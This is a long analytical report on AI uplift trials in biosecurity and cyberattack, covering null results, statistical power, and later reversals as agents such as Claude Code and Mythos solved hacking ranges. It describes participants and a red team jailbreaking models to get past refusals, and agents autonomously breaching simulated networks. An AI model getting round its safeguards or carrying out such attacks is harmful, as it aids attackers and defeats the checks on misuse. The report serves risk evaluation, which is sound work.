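# Early Null Results on AI Capability That Later Reversed, and What They Imply for Biology

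## The argument from other fields to biology

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), uplift is how much better a person performs with AI than with only ordinary resources such as the internet. If beginners with a search engine finish a task 10% of the time, and similar beginners who also have an AI model finish it 30% of the time, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Governments and AI companies worry most about uplift on dangerous tasks, because a model that lets untrained people break into computer networks or make a biological weapon increases the number of people who can do so.

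Several early experiments found that AI gave little or no uplift, but in some fields newer models soon did what the earlier ones could not. Biology has also had disappointing results, including one from a large laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Some analysts expect newer models to overturn these results too. Their critics reply that making something in a laboratory takes physical work that better software does not do.

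### How researchers measure uplift

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their results. For example, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers gave AI tools to half of 157 participants and set hacking challenges for both groups. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the AI. If participants had chosen for themselves, the difference might have arisen because keener or more skilled people chose to use AI.

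The comparison group needs as much attention as the group with AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies allow the comparison group only basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software. A model may help people a great deal if they otherwise have only a search engine but add nothing if they can ask an expert, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group could use. Of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews, six concerned biology. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

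A null result is a study result in which researchers found no statistically significant difference, meaning that any difference they saw could plausibly be due to chance. It does not prove that there is no difference. In the 2025 biology trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a wet lab (a laboratory where people physically handle biological materials), and those with AI did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those with the internet alone. A reversal is a later finding of clear AI capability or uplift where an earlier study found little or none. The lag is the time between the models tested in the null result and the first models shown to overturn it.

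People can also use the same model in two different ways. In chatbot use, a person asks the model questions and carries out the work. An agent is a model that carries out a task itself, using tools over many steps. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the challenges from the earlier hacking trial. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text from a target system. The agent was Claude Code, a program through which the AI company Anthropic's models can run commands on a computer, and it solved every challenge in under an hour. The models in the retest were less than a year newer than those in the trial, but they were also used differently. In the trial people did the hacking with a chatbot's advice, while in the retest the software did nearly all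 of it.

### The argument in premises

The case for expecting biology to follow the other fields has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In several fields, early tests found that AI gave little help.
2. Later models overturned those findings, often quickly.
3. Biology's null results are like those early findings in the respects that matter.

Therefore, one should expect biology's null results to fall on a similar timescale.

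Premises 1 and 2 concern the past, so a reader can check them against the studies. Premise 3 is harder to assess, because accepting it requires a view of why the earlier findings reversed and some reason to think the same cause operates in a laboratory. The conclusion contains two predictions, that the null results in biology will reverse and that they will do so soon. A reader could accept the first and reject the second.

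The second prediction has larger practical consequences. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a post by a researcher who helped run the biology trial. The researcher argues that AI companies should build safeguards before any trial shows they are needed, because filters against biological misuse probably take teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for a positive trial will start too late if biology's lag is under a year, but it has time to wait if the lag is ten years.

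Uplift trials are also slow, which is one reason to look to other fields for guidance. According to the same post, the biology trial took the dedicated work of four people for over a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Researchers can quickly rerun a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on each new model, but to repeat a trial they must recruit new participants, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Another interviewee complained that readers of these studies conflate how well people perform with AI today with how well they would perform a few years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at using it. A trial measures the first, but policymakers usually want to know the second, which requires further evidence about how quickly things change.

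### Who argues this way

The numbered argument above is a reconstruction, since the analysts who make parts of it mostly give only one or two of its steps. The fullest statement of the step from another field to biology is in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an August 2026 article by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The title refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software pushed AI-assisted hacking to the top of the US government's AI agenda. Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies and government agencies so that they could repair their systems. Two months later, it released another model, Fable, to the public, and officials feared that users would get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company withdrew the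 model worldwide until the department relented.

SecureBio wants governments to prepare for a biological version of this episode. It argues in the article that hacking ability came first and that "the same story will unfold in biology". Its evidence is a chart that relates models' abilities in hacking to their abilities in biology, and its own Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score. The benchmarks range from help with laboratory troubleshooting to writing code that operates laboratory machines. Scores have risen over successive generations of models, though some newer models score below older ones from the same family. SecureBio attributes the lower scores to added safeguards that make these models refuse risky questions.

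This is an argument from one rising capability to another. It does not mention null results or uplift trials, so it does not rely on premise 1. It supports premise 3 only if benchmark scores track what people can do with a model's help. A reader commenting on the article questioned this, asking how anyone would prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The index alone is not enough to show this, because it measures the performance of models, not of the people who use them.

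SecureBio also concedes the fact its critics rely on: "In biology, real-world harm requires physical execution." A model can find a flaw in a program, write the code to exploit it and act on the target system directly, whereas in biology a user still has to acquire materials, get access to equipment and work within the limits of a laboratory. SecureBio concludes from this that dangerous capability in biology will probably emerge gradually, with no single clear line to cross, so governments need good tests in place early. The article calls for giving independent evaluators access to models, adopting standard tests, and keeping advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. It does not estimate how much delay the physical work might add. Many of these measures would be worthwhile even if the delay were long, but the prediction of a biological "Mythos moment" depends heavily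 on how long it is.

The same organisation published a second article, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), written with researchers at the policy institute RAND. It gives two possible explanations for the null result in the 2025 trial. The trial may have confirmed how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from others, or the models of mid-2025 may just not have been good enough. The researchers went through the participants' conversations with the models and found consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. This argument doesn't depend on hacking or programming, but it still bears on premise 3, because better models could overturn a null result that came from bad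 advice.

The METR post is more cautious. It describes the trial as a "mid-2025 snapshot" and proposes running new trials about twice a year, which would make sense only if the answer might change. It also treats the null result as evidence that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had thought, and leaves open whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the study.

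### The opposing position

The reply to this argument is that hacking and programming happen inside a computer, so a sufficiently good model can do the whole task, and the user's lack of skill stops mattering. A laboratory procedure has physical bottlenecks: steps that need materials, equipment, hands or waiting time, and that limit the whole task however good the advice is. If beginners fail because of those steps, even flawless advice would leave them roughly where they were in the 2025 trial, and reversals in software would be irrelevant.

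Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the case by comparing biology to plumbing and surgery, trades that people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. AI would change the picture significantly if the hard part of making a weapon were finding information, but it has less to contribute if the hard part is carrying out procedures that depend on feel and years of practice. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in a Georgetown University journal of international affairs, extends the objection from individual skill to organisation. A weapons programme has to join many stages of development together and keep an organisation working while it does so, and the article argues that assessments of AI risk underestimate both. This second objection would still apply if novices succeeded at a set of laboratory tasks with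 AI, because they would not have shown that they could run a programme.

Both objections are to premise 3, not premises 1 or 2, so an opponent can accept every reversal in other fields and still reject the conclusion. Defenders of the argument have an answer on premise 3, though it concerns people more than models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, and that critics fail to distinguish these skills from expert judgment, which takes years to develop.

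### Choosing a reference class

The disagreement stems from the difficulty of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. For example, someone who wants to know how long a new kitchen will take can look up how long other people's kitchens took, which is often more accurate than adding up the builder's estimates. But the project also belongs to other classes, such as jobs in century-old houses and jobs by the same builder, and the averages for these classes may differ widely. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, and no formula picks out the right class.

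The forecast for biology's null results also depends on the reference class. If they belong with early null results on AI, they look likely to reverse within a year or two. If they belong with attempts to speed up physical tasks through better information, a reversal looks slower and less certain. Models already do well on a third class, tests of biological knowledge. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Later that year, the laboratory trial found no significant effect on whether novices could finish the work. A forecaster who used benchmark results as the reference class would have expected a large effect in that trial, and the result did surprise most of the experts and experienced forecasters who made predictions.

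A forecaster can narrow the reference class by asking what caused the earlier reversals and keeping only the cases whose cause also applies to biology. But few reversals are well documented, and a class that closely resembles biology may contain only one or two. How cases enter the class also matters, because a null result attracts more notice when a new model has just overturned it than when it still stands.

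Premises 1 and 2 depend on what counts as a null result and as a reversal, which the next section discusses. The sections on cyberattack, on programming, and on mathematics, diagnosis and forecasting then test those two premises field by field. The report also considers cases outside biology in which a later or physical step held gains back, which challenge premise 3. It separately examines the claim in premise 2 that reversals came "often quickly" and how people picked the cases. It then tests premise 3 against evidence from biology, first from the trials and then from the physical steps of laboratory work, before the final section turns to the conclusion.

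## What a null result shows, and what counts as reversing it

A trial can end in a null result for three reasons. The models may not have helped the participants. They may have helped a little, but the study was too small to distinguish the effect from chance. Or they may have been able to help, but the test did not draw out that ability, perhaps because the models refused to answer or the participants did not know how to use them.

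These reasons lead to different forecasts. If the study was too small, a larger one might find an effect with the same models. A better-designed test might also find one if the models refused to cooperate. If the models didn't help because their advice was bad, newer models can fix that, but they may make no difference if something other than advice held people back. Two studies from January 2024, among the earliest to compare AI with the internet alone on biological threats, show how hard it is to tell these reasons apart.

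### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team study, in which researchers play the part of attackers. RAND formed 45 researchers into 15 teams of three and gave each team seven weeks to plan a biological attack. The main comparison covered 12 teams across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9.

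The four teams without AI averaged 3.52 and the eight teams with it averaged 3.30, so the plans made with AI were slightly worse. The p-value was 0.64, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%.

How much this null result shows depends on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. The published scores suggest that this is roughly the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant, so a true improvement of 1.0 point would have reached significance only about half the time. The true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have the 80% power that researchers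 usually aim for. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better.

The study is therefore decent evidence against a large effect. No team's plan reached the score of 7 needed for a satisfactory rating, so these models did not turn unworkable plans into workable ones. But the researchers would probably have missed an improvement of half a point. They estimate that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. It would be closer to twenty times larger under the usual rule that halving the detectable effect takes four times as many teams.

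Refusals may also have hidden some of what the models could do. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching. The other answered more, but its users lost time checking its answers and getting around its safeguards. RAND responded by adding a team skilled in jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get answers a model would normally refuse to give. This team scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 teams.

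The chat logs do not support the conclusion that refusals caused the null result. The team earned its score mostly by reading academic papers carefully, and it did not need jailbreaks for the central parts of its plan. Only four judges scored that plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had AI. Two teams with little experience of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25 with a model's help, but no comparable team worked without one, so their scores cannot show whether AI helped novices.

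In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected to how RAND presented the result. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its researchers had tested only whether the models improved a written plan.

### OpenAI's test of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of individuals. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Everyone attempted five research tasks, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that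 did not refuse dangerous questions, so refusals are a much less likely explanation for their results. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, on a ten-point scale. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, but OpenAI used a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there were 50 possible comparisons. If AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold would be about 92%. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is 0.5% for the ten accuracy tests (five tasks in two groups) and 0.1%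 for all 50 comparisons.

A rough calculation shows how this affected the study's power. It assumes 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test (one that looks only for improvement, as OpenAI's did) and a standard deviation of two points, meaning that scores typically fell about two points from the average. The standard deviation is illustrative, and the detectable effects are proportional to it.

| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Effect detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 on one task |
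|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.4 points | about 45% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.0 points | about 14% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 2.3 points | about 5% |

So on any single task, the study would probably have missed a gain as large as the one OpenAI saw among its experts. The company acknowledges that it could detect only very large effects. The scoring may have made this worse because, as Walsh points out, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, so one mistake could give a mostly correct answer a low score.

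Averaging each person's accuracy over all five tasks reduces the effect of this luck. In a footnote, OpenAI says that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that this was the right test. He writes that the correction protects against researchers who try many comparisons and report whichever one happens to be significant, but that this study had one obvious question, whether AI made people more accurate.

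That is a reasonable objection, though a single test is most convincing when researchers commit to it before they see the data. Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. Experts with AI did better on all five tasks, which he compares to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did every task, so if the AI group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on all of them. He also highlights one task on which four of 25 experts with AI reached a high score, against one of 25 without. If AI made no difference, at least four of those five successes would still fall in the AI group about 17% of the time. He proposes a larger study of experts with a single test fixed in advance, which would do much to settle the question.

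The dispute is partly about whether a false alarm or a missed effect is worse. Standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but OpenAI concedes that for dangerous capabilities a missed effect may be far more harmful. A lower threshold for concern makes sense if the response is another study or an easy precaution. But a forecaster who lowers the threshold for this study should lower it for every other study too, or early null results will start to appear reversed for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

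Even a large study can miss an effect. Some of OpenAI's participants never used the model they had access to, and the model could not browse the web or run data analysis. Trial researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that people in the comparison group may secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured difference, and that complete beginners with AI may gain little until they have had months of practice. A company may also update its model during a trial, and one interviewee had seen the same model begin to refuse many more requests. Another warned that a null result on one route to a goal does not rule out help on untested routes.

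### The evidence at the end of 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this research and judged it immature, whether its findings were alarming or reassuring. In the most alarming study, Soice and colleagues (2023) asked three small groups of students with no scientific training to question chatbots about planning a biological attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but no group worked with the internet alone, so the study couldn't show what the chatbots had added. RAND and OpenAI did include internet-only groups, but their studies had few participants. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the sample size or saying clearly whether the result was significant.

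The four studies were also not fully independent of each other. Peppin and colleagues note that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of them. It supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of the eight judges, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. If its specialists misjudged which information matters to an attacker, the same error could affect both null results. None of the four studies followed participants into a laboratory, so none could show whether better information leads to a working weapon.

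Peppin and colleagues conclude that the available evidence does not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, but also that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. The evidence supports their claim that nobody had demonstrated a substantial effect, but the studies were too small to establish their stronger claim that access to current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk". By the time Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) published the final version in June 2025, Anthropic had reported that its newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. They kept their conclusion, noting that such scores may not translate into real-world capability.

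### Four kinds of reversal

People use the word "reversal" for several different findings that support different conclusions. The clearest case is a repeat of the same test, with the same kind of user and a newer model. If people now benefit where they did not before, the better model probably removed the original obstacle, and the result is good evidence about similar tasks. But the model may not be the only thing that changed. As an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, people tested six months later will be more used to working with AI. The safest design gives some participants the old model and others the new one at the same time.

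Researchers also need to compare the sizes of the two effects, not just whether each was significant. Suppose someone repeated OpenAI's study with a newer model and 500 experts, and found a significant gain of 0.9 points. The gain would be almost identical to the original 0.88, even though the result would look like a reversal. It would be significant because the sample was larger, and the newer model might be no better than GPT-4.

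In other cases, AI completes the same test alone. In the hacking retest by Sperisen and colleagues, for example, an agent solved the challenges that people had earlier attempted with a chatbot's advice. This shows that the model can do the task, but uplift concerns what people can do. To infer uplift from this result, a forecaster has to show that an ordinary user could start the agent and get the same result. That is plausible for hacking, but it does not follow for laboratory work, where somebody still has to handle the materials.

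A model's score on its own can also understate how much it helps people. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI found that novices scored 20–30% on long biology questions with the internet and 50–70% with help from its GPT-4o model. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o alone scored roughly zero on what appears to be the same test. The comparison is loose because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between. But a person using a model can break a problem into parts, notice a bad answer and ask again, which a model answering in one attempt cannot do. A model's score can also overstate how much it helps. In 2025, models outscored most virologists on written questions, while novices in the laboratory trial got no significant benefit.

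Sometimes the later positive result comes from a different test. In autumn 2024, again according to Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. This is evidence that a newer model helped experts with planning, but it reverses the January study only to the extent that the tasks, participants and scoring were alike. A different test may be easier. And if researchers run enough different tests, some will come out positive by chance, a problem the Bonferroni correction is designed to address.

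Negative claims based on a stand-in test need the same caution. OpenAI said that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make such weapons, and relied on three multiple-choice tests as stand-ins for laboratory help. Planned Obsolescence argues that a stand-in supports such a claim only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. The model did not fail the test on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, where it scored 81% and experts using Google had scored about 79%.

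Finally, someone may reanalyse the original data and find that the null result had another cause, such as the choice of statistical test. If Marcus is right about OpenAI's study, GPT-4 was already helping experts in January 2024 and the statistical correction hid the effect. No newer model was involved, so the case has no lag and can't show how quickly AI improves. Premise 1 also loses an example, because the early test had in fact found an effect.

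## Cyberattack studies rerun with newer models

In July 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), which tested whether a chatbot makes people better at hacking. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were specialists in attacking computer systems, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as an assistant. The researchers recorded how many phases of each challenge people completed and how long each phase took.

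With the model, the non-specialists completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The specialists completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither change in the number of phases completed was statistically significant. No non-specialist finished a whole challenge, with or without AI.

The design makes these numbers hard to interpret. Everyone worked without AI first, so people may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised, which would exaggerate the model's help. Some people also ran late and had meetings to get to, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make its help look smaller. Meta could have separated the effect of practice from that of AI by giving half the participants the model first. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects. The 22% gain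 among 31 non-specialists could come from the model's help, practice or luck.

In 2024, Meta also tested Llama 3 working without a human. In 85 runs against a simulated target, the model surveyed the network competently, but every attempt to break in failed. The researchers used a simple set-up and warned that the model might get further with better software built around it.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

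The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to run a larger and better-designed study. This trial, by Aguirre and colleagues, involved 157 people and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including some with cybersecurity experience. They faced three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack. The models, which people used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

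Estimates of how much AI helped participants complete a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI.

The trial is much stronger evidence about the harder chains than about the easiest one. Suppose novices made up half the sample and 20% of them could finish the easiest chain without AI. A true gain of 18 percentage points would then have reached statistical significance only about 40% of the time, so the trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help for beginners. On the harder chains, widespread failure limits how much AI could have helped. If all 78 or so people with AI had failed, the true success rate would be unlikely to exceed about 4%. A few may have succeeded,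 which would raise that limit somewhat, but the trial would still have been unlikely to miss a large benefit from these chatbots.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, this comparison would understate the time it saved.

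Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse to answer. Of those, 40% (roughly 16 people, or about a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals probably slowed participants down, but it is unclear how many more would have finished if no model had refused.

### The retest with agents

RAND then retested the challenges with Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved all of them for less than $20. Sperisen and colleagues wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

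| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Type of use | Chatbot | Agent |
| Who did the hacking | Novices and technical participants | The agent, with minimal human oversight |
| Time | Eight hours available | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | Agents solved all of them |

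In at least one run, a model found and used progress that a different model had made on the same system. This slightly weakens the comparison, because the run's time and cost were probably lower than if the model had started from scratch. It is unlikely to change the overall result, since the gap between near-universal failure and complete success is so large. RAND treats the incident as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

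Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS. RAND published its null result on 28 May and the retest on 25 June. When the null result came out, it described chatbots from the previous year, although the public could already use a model that would solve the same challenges when run as an agent. The trial was accurate about the models it tested, but a policymaker who took it as a description of AI in May 2026 would have been badly misled.

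### What caused the reversal

RAND's retest changed the models, the type of use and the person's role at once. Refusals may have changed too, since half of the trial's AI users met them while simple prompts were enough in the retest. To help separate the effects of these changes, researchers could run the trial's own models as agents. They could also ask new participants to attempt the challenges with Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

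Other evidence suggests that better models were necessary. Llama 3 failed when acting alone in 2024, although Meta's simple set-up may have held it back. AISI has since repeatedly tested models on the same simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of these ranges. No human does the hacking in these tests, so more experienced users cannot explain any improvement from one model to the next.

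But agents were already capable when RAND's participants were struggling. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models released up to October 2025 completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks without human help, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. AISI had also tested its first model that could complete some expert-level tasks. Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions in 2025, and it solved nothing in two of the hardest contests that spring. In a June contest between teams from technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more over the next two days.

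So agents built on the trial's own models would probably have solved some of RAND's challenges, though perhaps not the hardest ones. The software around a model can make a large difference. On a programming benchmark in late 2024, AISI found that the best such software raised success rates by almost 40% compared with a very basic agent. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes a similar change in research by the security company Forescout. The company first tested whether someone with limited experience could use chatbots to find and exploit software flaws. When it repeated the research with agents, some public models succeeded without elaborate prompting, but only a few handled the harder tasks well. The two rounds were about a year apart, so this comparison also mixes the effect of newer models with the effect of using agents.

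Removing the human probably also mattered a great deal. Someone working with a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out, notice what went wrong and describe the problem accurately. Beginners can fail at any of these steps even when the advice is good. An agent reads the result of each action directly and tries again, so there are far fewer points at which the user's inexperience can cause the attempt to fail.

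What the case implies for biology depends on how much of the change came from better advice and how much from removing the novice. Better advice could also help in a laboratory, but the novice cannot be removed while a person still does the work by hand. RAND's two studies are compatible with either explanation, but the evidence on 2025 agents suggests that removing the novice mattered a good deal.

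Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, but the researchers ran the agents themselves. A novice might be put off by the installation or not know what to do when a process stalls. The researchers acknowledge the installation problem and note that a chatbot can help with it. Their inference is reasonable for these challenges because the user has so little left to do, but an uplift trial in which novices used agents would test it directly.

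### Targets without defenders

Capture-the-flag challenges are easier than real attacks because their designers put weaknesses in the target for contestants to find, and nobody is watching for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues say these challenges may soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and call for tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

Opus 4.6, which had solved RAND's challenges, still had difficulty with longer attacks. It completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates an attack on a company network and that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos averaged 22 steps in April 2026 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also succeeded on 73% of AISI's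 expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 had described fully autonomous attacks as limited because, as TechInformed reported, models "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The April result did not strictly contradict that judgment, since three successes in ten attempts is not reliable, but it showed that the limit was already weakening. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos that completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* also reports that this version completed an industrial control system range, which no earlier model had passed, in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since chance would produce a gap at least that large more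 than a third of the time. The success on the second range strengthens the case for real progress.

AISI also found that performance rose steadily each time it multiplied the computing a model could use on an attempt, with no sign of the gains levelling off. The same model can therefore fail a test with little computing and pass it with more. When a null result is overturned, forecasters should check how much computing each test allowed before attributing the whole change to a newer model.

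AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in a system and then work out how to use it, and these are separate skills. There is much better evidence that Mythos was a sudden advance in using weaknesses than in finding them.

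Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a weakness. On this scale, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found little difference between the two models, partly because they used a weaker version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

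The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may not be due to the new model alone, because the programme also came with up to $100 million in credits for using it. Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much looking for them. Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 vulnerabilities, according to IAPS.

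The result for curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, supports this more modest view. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that were false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the maintainers had used before. But if those tools had already found nearly everything, even a much better model would have had little left to find. The curl result therefore shows that older AI tools were good at finding flaws, but it is poor evidence of how Mythos would perform on less thoroughly checked software.

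Other users found more flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 with Mythos and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, but the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* describes several companies that got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

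AI has not necessarily made skill irrelevant. RAND's agents needed almost no expertise because each challenge had a definite, easily checked solution. In real software, someone has to decide which reported flaws are genuine and which matter. According to Epoch AI, Mythos reduced that work because it could often confirm a flaw by exploiting it. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers would learn these tools more easily than defenders because they already understand how attacks work. That may be true of experienced criminals, but it does not apply to the novices in RAND's trial.

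### Harder networks

By December 2026, AISI had partly answered its own doubts about well-defended systems. It had built Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

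The agents received a goal and no further help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired the tools they needed, something AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. These attacks were slower and more expensive than the ones in RAND's retest, but still cheap compared with hiring a skilled professional for the same length of time.

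The defences were still incomplete. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main limitations. The range had automated protection, but no security team monitored it or responded to the intrusion. One important security feature was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, the range was also small and had no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

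These limitations leave open how the models would do against people trying to stop them, but the result answers one objection to the earlier tests, that models succeed only when someone has planted a route for them. AISI tested what the models can do alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

A second set of tests used real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, which suggests that some kinds of attack on real systems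 remained out of reach.

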